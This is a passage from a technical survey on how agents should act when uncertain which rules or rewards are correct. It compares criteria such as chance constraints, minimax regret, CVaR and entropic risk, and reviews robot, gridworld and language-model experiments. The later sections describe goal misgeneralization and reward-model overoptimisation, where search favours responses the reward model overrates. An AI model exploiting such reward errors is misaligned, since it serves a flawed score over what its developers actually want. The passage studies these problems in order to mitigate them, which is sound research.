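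All three criteria also depend on how the designer divides the possibilities. Suppose P has a credence of 85% and F has 15%. With δ = 10%, the agent keeps both and leaves the records, since 8.5 − 15 is negative. Now suppose the designer replaces F with three prohibitions, for legal records, tax records and audits, each of which has a credence of 5% and forbids this deletion. P and one prohibition are enough to reach 90%, so the agent drops the other two, calculates 8.5 − 5 = 3.5 and deletes the records, even though the total credence that deletion is forbidden is still 15%. The expected-value criterion gives the same answer in both cases because it adds up all three prohibitions.

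The most-likely criterion can fail in the same way. If the agent has 40% credence in P and 10% in each of six separate prohibitions, it deletes the records despite having 60% credence that it shouldn't. Maximum coverage has the opposite effect because it counts each additional version of a prohibition as a full vote.

### Setting a dinner table

In the main experiment, a robot arm had to place eight pieces. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl formed a stack, so they had to be placed in that order. The other five pieces could be placed at any time, which left 6,720 valid orders.

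Shah, Li and Shah had credences from several sets of demonstrations and chose the set of 30 demonstrations because it left the most uncertainty, with 25 candidate formulas. The candidates' clauses overlapped with those of the true formula by an average of 85%, weighted by credence, but the true formula ranked only fourth.

The researchers trained a policy for each criterion except maximum coverage, in a simulation where each attempt to place an object had an 80% chance of success. They then ran each policy 20,000 times in simulation and 20 times on the robot.

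| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders in simulation | Violations in 20 robot runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 | 8 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 | 0 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 | 0 |
| Expected satisfaction | 25 | 3 | 1,962 | 0 |

The most-likely policy failed about half the time because the top formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints. For instance, if the formula did not require the dinner plate to go down before the small plate, it would allow 13,440 orders, of which exactly half are valid. A policy with no preference among these orders would break the true rule in half its runs.

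The other three policies almost never failed. The difference between 3 and 5 violations could easily be chance, and even 13 is less than one run in a thousand. The policies also chose their actions with a small amount of randomness, which would lead to some violations.

Following more formulas made the robot less flexible. Under the expected-satisfaction policy, it tried to respect every clause in all 25 formulas, so it used fewer than half as many different orders as under either chance-constrained policy. The policy also had to track 3,025 combinations of progress through the formulas, compared with 449 for δ = 0.1 and 193 for the top formula alone. The 21 formulas that δ = 0.1 left out together held at most 10% of the credence. Including them greatly reduced flexibility and increased computation, with no clear effect on safety.

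### Protection from overlapping rules

With δ = 0.3, the policy used only the three formulas the agent considered most probable. The true formula ranked fourth, so the policy left it out, yet the agent broke it in only 13 of 20,000 runs.

The likely explanation is that the three formulas together contained all the necessary constraints. The top formula lacked one, so the second or third must have supplied it. Each formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", so a run that satisfies all three satisfies every clause in them.

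The same thing could happen in the records case. Suppose the company's true rule requires the agent to make a backup and get a manager's approval before deleting anything. The agent has considered two rules, one that requires only the backup and one that requires only the approval. If it follows both, it obeys the true rule even though it never considered that rule, but if it follows only the more probable one, it breaks the true rule every time it deletes something.

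Bayat and Jungers (2026) state in *NL2RCtrl* that an agent that satisfies a combination of candidate formulas also satisfies the intended formula if the combination logically implies it, even when the intended formula is not among the candidates. Adding a candidate can only make the combination stricter, so it never removes this protection, though it may make the task impossible.

Overlap therefore helps when the candidate rules differ mainly in which precautions they require, and the agent can take them all at once. It does not help when one rule requires what another forbids, or when none of the rules the agent keeps includes the missing precaution. Table setting is a favourable case, because the order of the plates rarely conflicts with anything else.

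### What overconfidence might have done

The experiment used a single set of credences, so it can't show directly how over- or underconfidence would have affected the robot. For a rough estimate, suppose the four most probable formulas had credences of 35%, 25%, 20% and 12%, with the remaining 8% spread evenly over the other 21. These numbers are invented, but with them the robot would keep the same formulas as in the experiment, four at δ = 0.1 and three at δ = 0.3. Distorting them with the exponents from the records case gives the following results.

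| Credences | Formulas kept at δ = 0.1 | Formulas kept at δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (γ = 1.56) | 3 | 2 |
| Undistorted | 4 | 3 |
| Underconfident (γ = 0.47) | 21 | 11 |

At δ = 0.1, the overconfident robot drops the true formula but keeps the three that led to only 13 violations. At δ = 0.3, it keeps two, and its safety depends on whether the second formula contains the constraint missing from the first. If it does not, the robot will probably fail about as often as the most-likely policy did. The underconfident robot keeps many more formulas, which makes it less flexible and requires more computation but should cause few violations.

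Neither distortion affects the most-likely policy. It fails half the time in every row because of the order in which the candidates are ranked.

### Later experiments

In a follow-up study, *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), 27 people each taught a robot to set a table. Each person gave two demonstrations and then judged three attempts by the robot. The most probable formula was the true one for 14 of the 21 people who taught the first task and for two of the six who taught the second. The robot then set the table three times for each person, using expected satisfaction, and made no mistakes in the 81 runs.

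The top formula was therefore wrong for 11 people without any visible harm. This supports the earlier finding that expected satisfaction can work even when the ranking is wrong. It is weaker evidence against the most-likely criterion, which the researchers did not test here, because following a top formula whose only error was being too strict would also have produced correct tables.

The same paper includes simulations in which the accuracy of the credences did vary. For each of six amounts of evidence, the researchers ran 200 trials with different true formulas, comparing a learner that saw only demonstrations with one that also asked about doubtful cases. The two ended up about equally confident, but the credences of the learner that saw only demonstrations were further from the true formula. The researchers suspect that repeated demonstrations caused this. If eight identical demonstrations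 all satisfy an unnecessary clause, the doubling described above makes a formula with that clause 256 times as likely as the same formula without it. However, the researchers measured only how close the credences were to the true formula, and did not compare how often agents using different criteria would have violated it.

Ecoffet and Lehman came closer to a systematic test in their trolley problems. They trained agents over a wide range of credences and supplied the credences as an input, so a designer could change them later without retraining. They then mapped the agent's choice for each combination of credence and stakes. For a single decision, the map for Nash voting matched the most-likely criterion. But their experiments didn't treat any theory as true, so they show where the agent's choices change but not how much worse a wrong credence makes those choices.

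### Setting the cut-off by testing

More recent methods for translating instructions into temporal logic choose a cut-off by testing it on past instructions whose correct formulas are known, rather than relying on the size of the credences. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) builds a formula step by step, and at each step keeps a set of possible answers large enough to include a correct one at a chosen rate. This resembles the chance-constrained criterion, except that tests on known cases determine the size of the set.

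Wang and colleagues keep the single most likely formula but withhold it when it looks unreliable. One warning sign is that the translator produces different formulas from the same input. This disagreement separated wrong translations from right ones with an AUC of 0.87 for one logic but only 0.66 for another, where 0.5 is chance. With a poor warning sign, the method is safe but not very useful, because it must withhold many correct translations. If 30% of translations are wrong and the designer tolerates accepting a wrong one in 5% of all cases, the system can accept 75% of translations with a perfect warning sign but only 17% with a worthless one.

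Bayat and Jungers's method deliberately uses overlap. It has a language model translate the same instruction into a formula many times, groups formulas that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups by how often they occur. It then requires the controller (the program that steers the vehicle or robot) to satisfy the top k formulas together. The frequencies do not need to be calibrated because they are used only for ranking.

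To choose k, the method counts the known cases in which it would have issued a controller although the combined formula did not imply the correct one. If there are L such cases out of n, it picks the smallest k for which

(L + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the acceptable rate of failure. With 99 known cases and an α of 5%, it can tolerate four failures. With fewer than 19 known cases, it can't certify a rate of 5% at all, and issues nothing. It also issues nothing when the top formulas contradict each other, whereas the chance-constrained criterion would follow whichever side had more credence.

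The guarantee holds only if new instructions resemble the known ones. Its error rate is measured over all instructions, including those for which the system declines to act, so if the system acts on only one instruction in ten, an α of 5% allows half of its controllers to be wrong. The limit also counts all violations equally. In the records case, where F is true in 5% of jobs, an agent that always deletes would meet the limit.

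## Guarding against bad cases

Four of the decision criteria give extra weight to the rules under which an action turns out badly. The worst-case criterion and minimax regret do this without using the credences. CVaR and the entropic criterion start from the credences and shift weight towards bad outcomes.

### Criteria that ignore the credences

Write r(a, i) for the payoff of action a if specification i is true. The worst-case criterion picks the action with the highest value of

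minᵢ r(a, i),

and minimax regret picks the action with the lowest value of

maxᵢ [best payoff available under i − r(a, i)],

where i runs over the support. When the storage agent can only delete the old records or leave them, the values are as follows.

| Action | Lowest payoff | Shortfall if P is true | Shortfall if F is true | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
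| Leave | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under both criteria, the agent leaves the records, whether its credence in F is 20%, 1% or one in a million. At the warranted credence of 5%, leaving them is worse than deleting them by an average of 4.5 per job. Over 1,000 jobs, the agent gives up 10 in each of the 950 where F is false, or 9,500, to avoid 50 losses of 100. The trade gets worse as F becomes rarer. If F were true in one job out of 10,000, the agent would give up 99,990 to avoid one loss of 100.

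The two criteria differ when the harm is small. Under minimax regret, the agent deletes the records if the harm is below 10, because leaving them could then cause the larger shortfall. With two actions and two rules, it always makes the same choice as an expected-value agent with a credence of 50% in each rule. Under the worst-case criterion, the agent leaves the records however small the harm is. If the harm is the original 100 and the agent may choose at random, under minimax regret it deletes the records in one job out of 11, which lowers the largest average shortfall from 10 to 9.1. Randomizing does not help under the worst-case criterion.

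The worst-case criterion and minimax regret also differ when every action has a low payoff under some specification. Suppose the support includes a third rule, under which the company owes a fine of 200 whatever the agent does. The lowest payoff of both actions is now −200, so the worst-case criterion no longer gives the agent a reason to leave the records alone. The third rule adds no shortfall to either action, so an agent using minimax regret still leaves the records alone.

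In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in how agents learn. They consider uncertainty about which situations an agent will face, not about which specification is true. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner does almost as well on average as one that goes to the cheese. They scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and prove that if at most a fraction ε of training mazes distinguish the two goals, some policy within ε of the best average payoff pursues the wrong goal. However, a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret stays within ε of the best payoff for every mix of mazes.

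Training for the worst-case payoff can fail here too, because the mazes with the lowest payoffs may be ones where no policy can do well. In experiments, agents trained with existing regret-based methods learned the wrong goal less often than agents trained the ordinary way, but still sometimes did. The theorems also assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, so they do not help an agent that is unsure of the rule itself.

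Neither criterion uses the size of a credence, so errors in size affect neither. But both are sensitive to errors in the support. Removing F turns an agent that never deletes into one that always does, and adding one absurd prohibition can stop the agent from doing anything useful.

In practice, the support is often a list of sampled reward functions, so the credences affect the outcome. If F has a credence of 5%, five independent samples miss it 77% of the time, 20 miss it 36% of the time, and 100 miss it 0.6% of the time. If an overconfident agent gives F a credence of only 1%, even 100 samples miss it 37% of the time.

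### CVaR

CVaR is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of the probability. Let q be the agent's credence in F. If q is below α, the worst fraction for deletion consists of F, with probability q, and enough of P to make up the remaining α − q. The CVaR of deleting is then

[−100q + 10(α − q)] / α = 10 − 110 · q/α.

This is the expected-value formula with q/α in place of q. Once q reaches α, F makes up the whole tail and CVaR equals the worst case, −100. The switching point is α/11, or 0.91% when α is 10%. All three agents in the records case therefore leave the records, although the overconfident one does so only narrowly, with a CVaR of −1.

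At an α of 20%, the overconfident agent calculates a CVaR of 4.5 and deletes the records. This matches the value the calibrated agent gets by plain averaging, because this α multiplies the credence in F by five, which exactly cancels the overconfident agent's error. A designer who knew the size of the error in advance could choose α this way, but would do better to correct the credence directly.

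*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives the general result behind this example. CVaR is the lowest expected payoff that can result from redistributing the probabilities without raising any outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. So an action's true expected payoff is at least its CVaR if the agent hasn't understated any specification's probability by more than that factor. With α at 10%, this guarantee holds even if the agent understates F's probability tenfold. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves a related result for errors in an agent's model of its environment, where an imaginary opponent can alter the probability of each step within an overall budget.

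CVaR and the chance-constrained criterion can lead to opposite choices even when both have a parameter of 10%. The chance-constrained criterion drops the least probable rules, while CVaR drops the best outcomes and keeps the bad ones, however improbable. CVaR also leads to the same choice if the designer splits F into several narrower prohibitions, because it adds up their probabilities.

### The entropic criterion

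For deletion, the entropic score, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], is

−β log[(1 − q) · exp(−10/β) + q · exp(100/β)].

With β at 20, the first exponential is about 0.61 and the second about 148, so even a small credence in F adds a lot to the total. The score is zero when q is about 0.27%, and above that the agent leaves the records alone. The next table shows how this threshold changes with α and β.

| CVaR tail fraction α | Switching point | Entropic β | Switching point |
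|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain average) | 9.1% | infinite (plain average) | 9.1% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 100 | 5.2% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 50 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 0.91% | 20 | 0.27% |
| 1% | 0.09% | 10 | 0.003% |

Unlike α, β has the same units as the payoffs, so doubling every payoff has the same effect on the agent's choices as halving β. At a β of 20, doubling the payoffs moves the switching point from 0.27% to 0.003%. An error in the scale of the rewards, such as one from a wrong rationality coefficient b, therefore changes how cautious an entropic agent is, but not how cautious a CVaR agent is.

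The entropic criterion is also much more sensitive to large harms. If the harm of a forbidden deletion doubles to 200, the switching point roughly halves under expected value (to 4.8%) and under CVaR at 10% (to 0.48%). Under the entropic criterion with a β of 20, it falls by a factor of about 150, to 0.0018%.

This makes a large difference when an agent is extremely overconfident. Suppose the warranted credence in F is 5%, deleting gains 10 if P is true, and the harm under F is whatever value is worst for the agent. The most the agent can lose per job by deleting is as follows.

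| Agent's credence in F | Expected value | CVaR, α = 10% | Entropic, β = 20 | Worst case or minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 490 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a million | 500,000 | 50,000 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Zero | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Under CVaR, the agent deletes only if the harm is at most G(α − q)/q, where G is the gain from a permitted deletion. If the warranted credence is p, the loss is therefore at most G(αp − q)/q. This limit is about a tenth of the one under expected value, but it still grows without bound as q approaches zero. Under the entropic criterion, the largest harm the agent will risk grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. When q is one in a million, that harm is 258, compared with about a million under CVaR.

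Being too cautious loses the agent at most 9.5 per job here. But the agent may take that loss in every job, while overconfidence causes losses only when F is true.

### How the other pessimistic scores fit in

When developers combine the scores of several reward models, they usually take the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of the entropic criterion. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a language model with a reward model.)

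In their derivation, the agent has a distribution p over the reward for an action. An imaginary opponent may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The score of the action is

min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)}.

The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescaling:

Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, with C = E_p[exp(−r/β)].

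For this Q, log(Q/p) equals −r/β − log C, so the opponent's penalty, β · KL(Q ‖ p), is −E_Q[r] − β log C. Adding the expected reward, E_Q[r], leaves −β log C, which is the entropic score. In the records case, with a β of 20 and a credence in F of 0.27%, the opponent raises that credence to about 40%, almost 150 times its original value. CVaR with α at 10% would allow at most a tenfold increase.

If β is very large, the opponent cannot afford to change p, and the score is the mean. If β is close to zero, changes are almost free, so the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest reward and the score is the minimum. For values in between, the score expands into a series,

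μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ is the mean reward, σ² the variance, and κ₃ the third central moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. If the agent's beliefs follow a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero, so the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). For other distributions, this variance penalty is only an approximation.

The approximation can set the switching point far too high for rare disasters. For deletion with a β of 20, it gives 2.5% instead of 0.27%. The overconfident agent, with its credence of 1%, would therefore delete the records under the approximation but leave them under the exact formula.

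The variance penalty can also be too harsh. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, eight of which give a response a high score while two give it a low one. Suppose the high scores are all 10 and the low scores are both 0, so the mean is 8 and the variance is 16. At a β of 0.5, the exact score is 0.8, but the variance penalty gives −8, which is lower than any of the models' scores. A developer using the penalty would prefer a response that all ten models score at −1, even though each model scores it lower than the first response.

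The penalty is proportional to the square of σ, so halving σ cuts the penalty to a quarter. An ensemble whose members share errors tends to understate σ. In the earlier example of five such models, a penalty based on the spread of their scores would be 59% of what it should be, and one calculated as if their errors were independent would be 12%.

Small ensembles also make the variance estimate noisy. With K models and normally distributed scores, its typical relative error is √(2/(K − 1)). This is about 71% for five models and 47% for ten, and reducing it to 10% takes about 200 models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the later terms in the series are even harder to estimate.

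They present 1/(2β) as a principled replacement for a penalty weight that developers would otherwise tune by hand. β is the RLHF coefficient that controls how far the language model may move from its starting point, and they use the same value for the opponent. They acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and that they set them equal for simplicity. They also suggest that hand-tuning may have been making up for miscalibration, in which case calibration matters more when the weight is fixed.

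The same paper includes a Bayesian derivation of β log E[exp(r/β)], under which uncertainty raises the score. With β at 20, an agent using this formula in the records case would delete unless its credence in F was above about 40%. The argument for pessimism therefore depends on wanting protection against an imagined opponent and does not follow from Bayesian reasoning alone.

### Inverse reward design

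*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that plans cautiously over inferred rewards. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She is thinking only of maps with dirt and grass, so her function doesn't penalize lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through lava.

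The method treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she probably chose a function that leads to good behaviour on her own maps. Those maps have no lava, so every penalty or reward for lava fits the evidence equally well and stays in the posterior. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave on Alice's maps under her function, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if she had demonstrated that behaviour. The better she is at writing reward functions, the more demonstrations the robot assumes.

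A robot that maximized expected reward would use the average of these reward functions, ignoring how much they disagree about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had a cautious robot plan for the worst of a set of sampled functions. On new maps where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot reliably avoided lava if it had a separate indicator for each terrain. It also did much better than the literal robot when it had only raw observations with 50 features and no indicator for lava. Both robots did worse when Alice wrote her reward function in terms of a classifier's labels. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had to infer rewards from behaviour planned on terrain that the classifier had already sorted, which made it harder to find a reward function that fitted and to get the uncertainty about it right.

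The robot did much better when it chose the worst function separately for each step than when it chose one for the whole path. The researchers suspect this was because a single sampled function has to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once to protect a whole path, and their approximate posterior contained few such functions.

As is usual with worst-case planning, the robot avoids unfamiliar things even if they are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function. If the robot represented terrain only by its colour values, and reward had to be a weighted sum of those values, probably no candidate reward function would describe what Alice wants.

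### What counts as zero

The researchers also had to choose a baseline for the robot to compare each reward with. Demonstrations and preference judgments reveal only differences between rewards, so the zero point of each inferred reward function is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every payoff under one specification does not change which action is better if that specification is true. It also does not change the robot's choice under expected value or minimax regret, but it can reverse that choice under the other three criteria.

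In the records case, leaving the records scores 0 under both rules. If the designer instead gives deletion a score of 0 under both rules, leaving the records must score −10 if P is true and +100 if F is true to keep the differences between the two actions the same.

| Criterion | Deletes below this credence in F if leaving scores 0 | Deletes below this credence in F if deleting scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
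| Expected value | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Minimax regret | Never deletes | Never deletes |
| Worst case | Never deletes | Always deletes |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 0.91% | 90.9% |
| Entropic, β = 20 | 0.27% | 40% |

(The entries for minimax regret and the worst case assume that the agent gives both rules nonzero probability.) With the second scoring, a CVaR agent, which is meant to be cautious, deletes the records even if it is 90% sure that doing so is forbidden. These criteria favor the option with the most certain score, so the designer has to make sure that option is safe. For the storage agent, leaving the records alone is a sensible zero point for the scores, because that is what would happen without the agent.

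Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the robot's starting position, its typical behaviour on Alice's maps, and the range of other paths available. Typical behaviour on Alice's maps worked best, which they attribute to how similar those maps were to the new ones. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

### Balancing the average against the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that planning only for bad cases can produce absurd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy road. Their method, BROIL, maximizes

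λ · (expected payoff) + (1 − λ) · CVaR,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. In the records case, if q is below α, this multiplies the credence in F by λ + (1 − λ)/α. With λ at one half and α at 10%, the factor is 5.5 and the switching point is 1.65%. For environments with a limited number of states and known dynamics, BROIL finds the best policy by linear programming, a standard and efficient way to optimize a linear quantity under linear constraints.

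In one test, a factory could replace a machine's parts at a fairly predictable cost or keep running the machine and risk expensive damage. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 possible reward functions. The policy that maximized average payoff never replaced any parts. The policy that maximized only CVaR, the average payoff in the worst 1% of cases, always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate policies had a slightly lower average payoff but did much better in the worst cases.

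In their second test, the agent's route depended on whether BROIL compared its payoff with the demonstrator's. The demonstrator crossed a grid using only white squares, which left the penalty for red squares unclear. When BROIL maximized the CVaR of the total payoff, with a tail fraction of 5%, the agent took a short cut through a red square, because a longer route over white squares might also carry a large penalty. When BROIL measured payoff relative to the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red entirely. Brown and colleagues call the second version "baseline regret". Unlike minimax regret, it compares the agent with a demonstrator rather than with the best possible action.

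*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to agents that learn by trial and error and can move continuously. In one task, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster through a grey area. The robot believed that being there would probably earn a bonus of 40 or 50, but had a 5% chance of a penalty of 40 and a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. The average outcome was +5, but the average over the worst tenth was −270. With λ near 1 the robot drove straight through, and with λ near 0 it took a longer way round.

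Training for caution alone (λ = 0) produced a policy with both a worse average and a worse CVaR than training with λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, because each update at λ = 0 uses only the few reward functions under which the current policy does badly. Replacing CVaR with the entropic criterion gave similar results.

Some caution can also improve ordinary performance. In another task, a robot learned from three pairs of demonstrations that it should pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border. Over 100 steps, an agent that maximized the average of the inferred reward functions collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps in the border. An agent that used the same inference method with the mixed objective collected 8.4 pieces and spent 0.1 steps there.

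The averaged reward function gave about as much weight to being in the white area as to collecting rubbish, so the first agent had little reason to do more than stay there. But many individual functions in the posterior penalized the white area, so an agent hedging against them had to collect rubbish. The comparison somewhat favors the mixed objective because the researchers reported results for the best λ value they tried.

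### Learning caution from an ensemble

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an ensemble could make an agent cautious without anyone telling it which actions are safe. The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards in a task with 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The reward was 1 for naming the digit correctly, 0 for naming it wrongly, and 0.25, whatever the image, for an eleventh action, which they interpret as asking for help.

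The *k-of-N* algorithm repeatedly draws N of these networks and improves the policy for the k networks under which it does worst. This approximates CVaR with a tail fraction of k/N, so 1-of-20 corresponds to about 5%. After training on digits, the agent saw pictures of clothing and letters, which none of the ten digit labels fit.

When the algorithm planned for each image separately, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. An agent using a single network asked on only about 2% of the clothing and 1% of the letters. The 1-of-20 agent still rarely asked for help on familiar kinds of images, doing so on about 2% of new digits. Many of the letters it did not ask about, such as "o" and "s", looked like digits.

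When the algorithm had to choose the worst networks for all the images together, the same agent asked for help on only 29% of the clothing images and 6% of the letters. A network that is pessimistic about one image may be optimistic about another, so no single network is pessimistic about every guess. The lava robot had the same problem when it chose one worst reward function for a whole path.

In a driving game, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training but also on the road afterward. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Caution helped because some networks had generalized the penalty for hitting obstacles in the ditches to obstacles on the road. If none had, the agents would have assigned zero probability to a penalty on the road, and no amount of caution would have helped.

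Mohammedalamen and colleagues also repeated the digit task with slightly noisy rewards and less training data. With 10% of the images, robust planning made the agent even more cautious than with the full set. With 1%, the agent showed no caution, because its networks had not learned that asking for help earns a small but reliable reward. A cautious criterion can lead an agent to a safe action only if the agent has enough evidence to recognize that the action is safe.

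Where an agent is cautious matters as well as how cautious it is. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating the harm that simulated robots would cause. One existing method overestimates harm everywhere, while the paper's own method does so mainly where the estimate is uncertain and the predicted harm is high. On a robot arm task, the existing method scored −1.5 for reward and 3.9 for harm, while the paper's method scored 3.9 for reward and 3.2 for harm. The results varied a lot between runs and concern uncertainty about consequences rather than rules, but they suggest that overestimating harm everywhere can make an agent less useful without making it safer.

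### Caution with good and bad posteriors

Bajgar and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the quality of the credences affects the value of caution. Using the same 100 gridworlds as in their calibration test, they derived two policies from each method's posterior, one that maximized the average payoff and one that maximized CVaR with a tail fraction of 10%. The table shows each policy's score under the true reward function and under the posterior from ValueWalk, the reference method. Under the true reward, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best policy.

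| Posterior used for planning | Policy maximizes | Payoff under the true reward | Average payoff under the reference posterior | CVaR under the reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

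Planning for CVaR made little difference to the true payoff with the two well-calibrated posteriors. The drop of 3.9 for QVIRL could be chance, given standard errors of about 2 on each figure. An agent that maximized the average under AVRIL's overconfident posterior did worse than one moving at random. Planning for CVaR with the same posterior raised the payoff by 59 points.

Bajgar and colleagues write that CVaR lowered the average payoff for all methods, but their figures show that it raised AVRIL's by both measures. Even so, the cautious AVRIL agent earned only about half as much as either agent with a good posterior. AVRIL's estimates were biased towards the prior as well as too confident, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from counteracting overconfidence.

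The improvement may come partly from staying near the squares that the demonstrations covered, which were at most 25 of the 64 in each world. Under the posterior, some of the other squares could be harmful. The policy that is best under the true reward does not avoid them, and its CVaR under the reference posterior is only −4.1. An agent that plans for CVaR would instead choose a safer policy that gets about three quarters as much reward.

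## Training language models against uncertain rewards

The agents in these examples mostly chose between a few actions. A language model can give an enormous number of responses to one prompt, and developers search among them for those a reward model scores highest. A response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the search also finds overrated responses.

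Developers search for high-scoring responses in two main ways. In *best-of-K sampling*, the language model generates K responses and a program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer gradually changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Overoptimisation* happens when either method keeps raising the score after true quality has begun to fall.

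### How search finds errors

Suppose the storage agent drafts K plans for clearing the old records and carries out the one with the highest score. One plan in 100 destroys protected records, for a payoff of −100, and every other plan earns 10. The reward model gives low scores to nine out of ten destructive plans. It fails to detect the rest and scores them above every harmless plan because they free the most space.

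| Plans drafted | Chance that the chosen plan is destructive | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 8.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −59.6 |

When the agent chooses from 96 or more plans, the chance that the chosen plan is destructive exceeds 9.1%, the point above which leaving the records alone has the higher expected value. A 1% credence that a plan is destructive is perfectly calibrated for randomly drafted plans but far too low for the winner of a large search. Calibration depends on the set of cases, and search changes the cases in which the agent acts.

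Afrin and Shihab give a general limit on how far best-of-K sampling can overstate quality. They assume that errors average zero over the responses the language model writes, and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Let z₁, …, z_K be the errors of the K responses. For any t above zero,

E[max z] ≤ (1/t) · log Σ E[exp(t·zₖ)] ≤ (log K)/t + t·v/2.

The first step works because the exponential of the largest error is one of the terms in the sum, and the second uses the assumption about large errors. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives

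average overstatement ≤ √(2v · log K).

By a similar argument, the chosen response is worse than the best of the K by at most twice this amount on average. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt adds to the overstatement but does not change which response is chosen.

For example, if four reward models have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the formula for correlated errors gives the mean of their scores an error variance of 0.625. With 32 responses, the limit is √(2 × 0.625 × 3.47) = 2.08. With 1,000 responses, it is 2.94, so 31 times as much sampling raises it by only 41%. Adding reward models doesn't lower the limit much. Even with an unlimited number of them at the same correlation, it would be 1.86 for 32 responses.

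The actual overstatement is usually smaller than the limit. If true quality follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, independent of the errors, the highest-scoring of 32 responses has an average score of 2.64 and an average quality of 1.62, so the score overstates quality by about 1, half the limit. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, and the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit.

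Quality still rises with K in this example because the errors are modest and unrelated to quality. The developer gets lower quality than the score indicates, but higher quality than a random response would give. The storage example turns out differently because its errors are rare and enormous. The assumption about large errors rules out such errors unless v is very high.

An agent with calibrated beliefs would correct for the overstatement. In the normal example, the best estimate of a response's quality is its score divided by 1 + v, and 2.64/1.625 is 1.62, the true average. This correction doesn't change the agent's choice if v is the same for every response, but it can if v varies. Suppose one response scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and a second scores 3 with an error variance of 4. Their estimated qualities are 1.6 and 0.6, so the agent should pick the first. An agent that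 believes the second response's error variance is only 0.5 would estimate its quality at 2.0 and pick it instead.

So an expected-value agent with good beliefs would discount uncertain scores even without being pessimistic, but it needs to know how large the errors are for each response.

The same limit applies to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, provided the errors still average zero given everything observed so far. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail when training keeps changing the language model. Reinforcement learning makes overrated kinds of response more common, so the scores of later responses tend to be too high.

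### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether pessimistic scores prevent this. Like Leo Gao and colleagues before them, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, which made true quality easy to measure. The 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better of two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these choices, changing only the random seed for fine-tuning. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the choices, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

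They compared the three usual ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean with a variance penalty. They used the combined scores to select responses from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters or to train the model.

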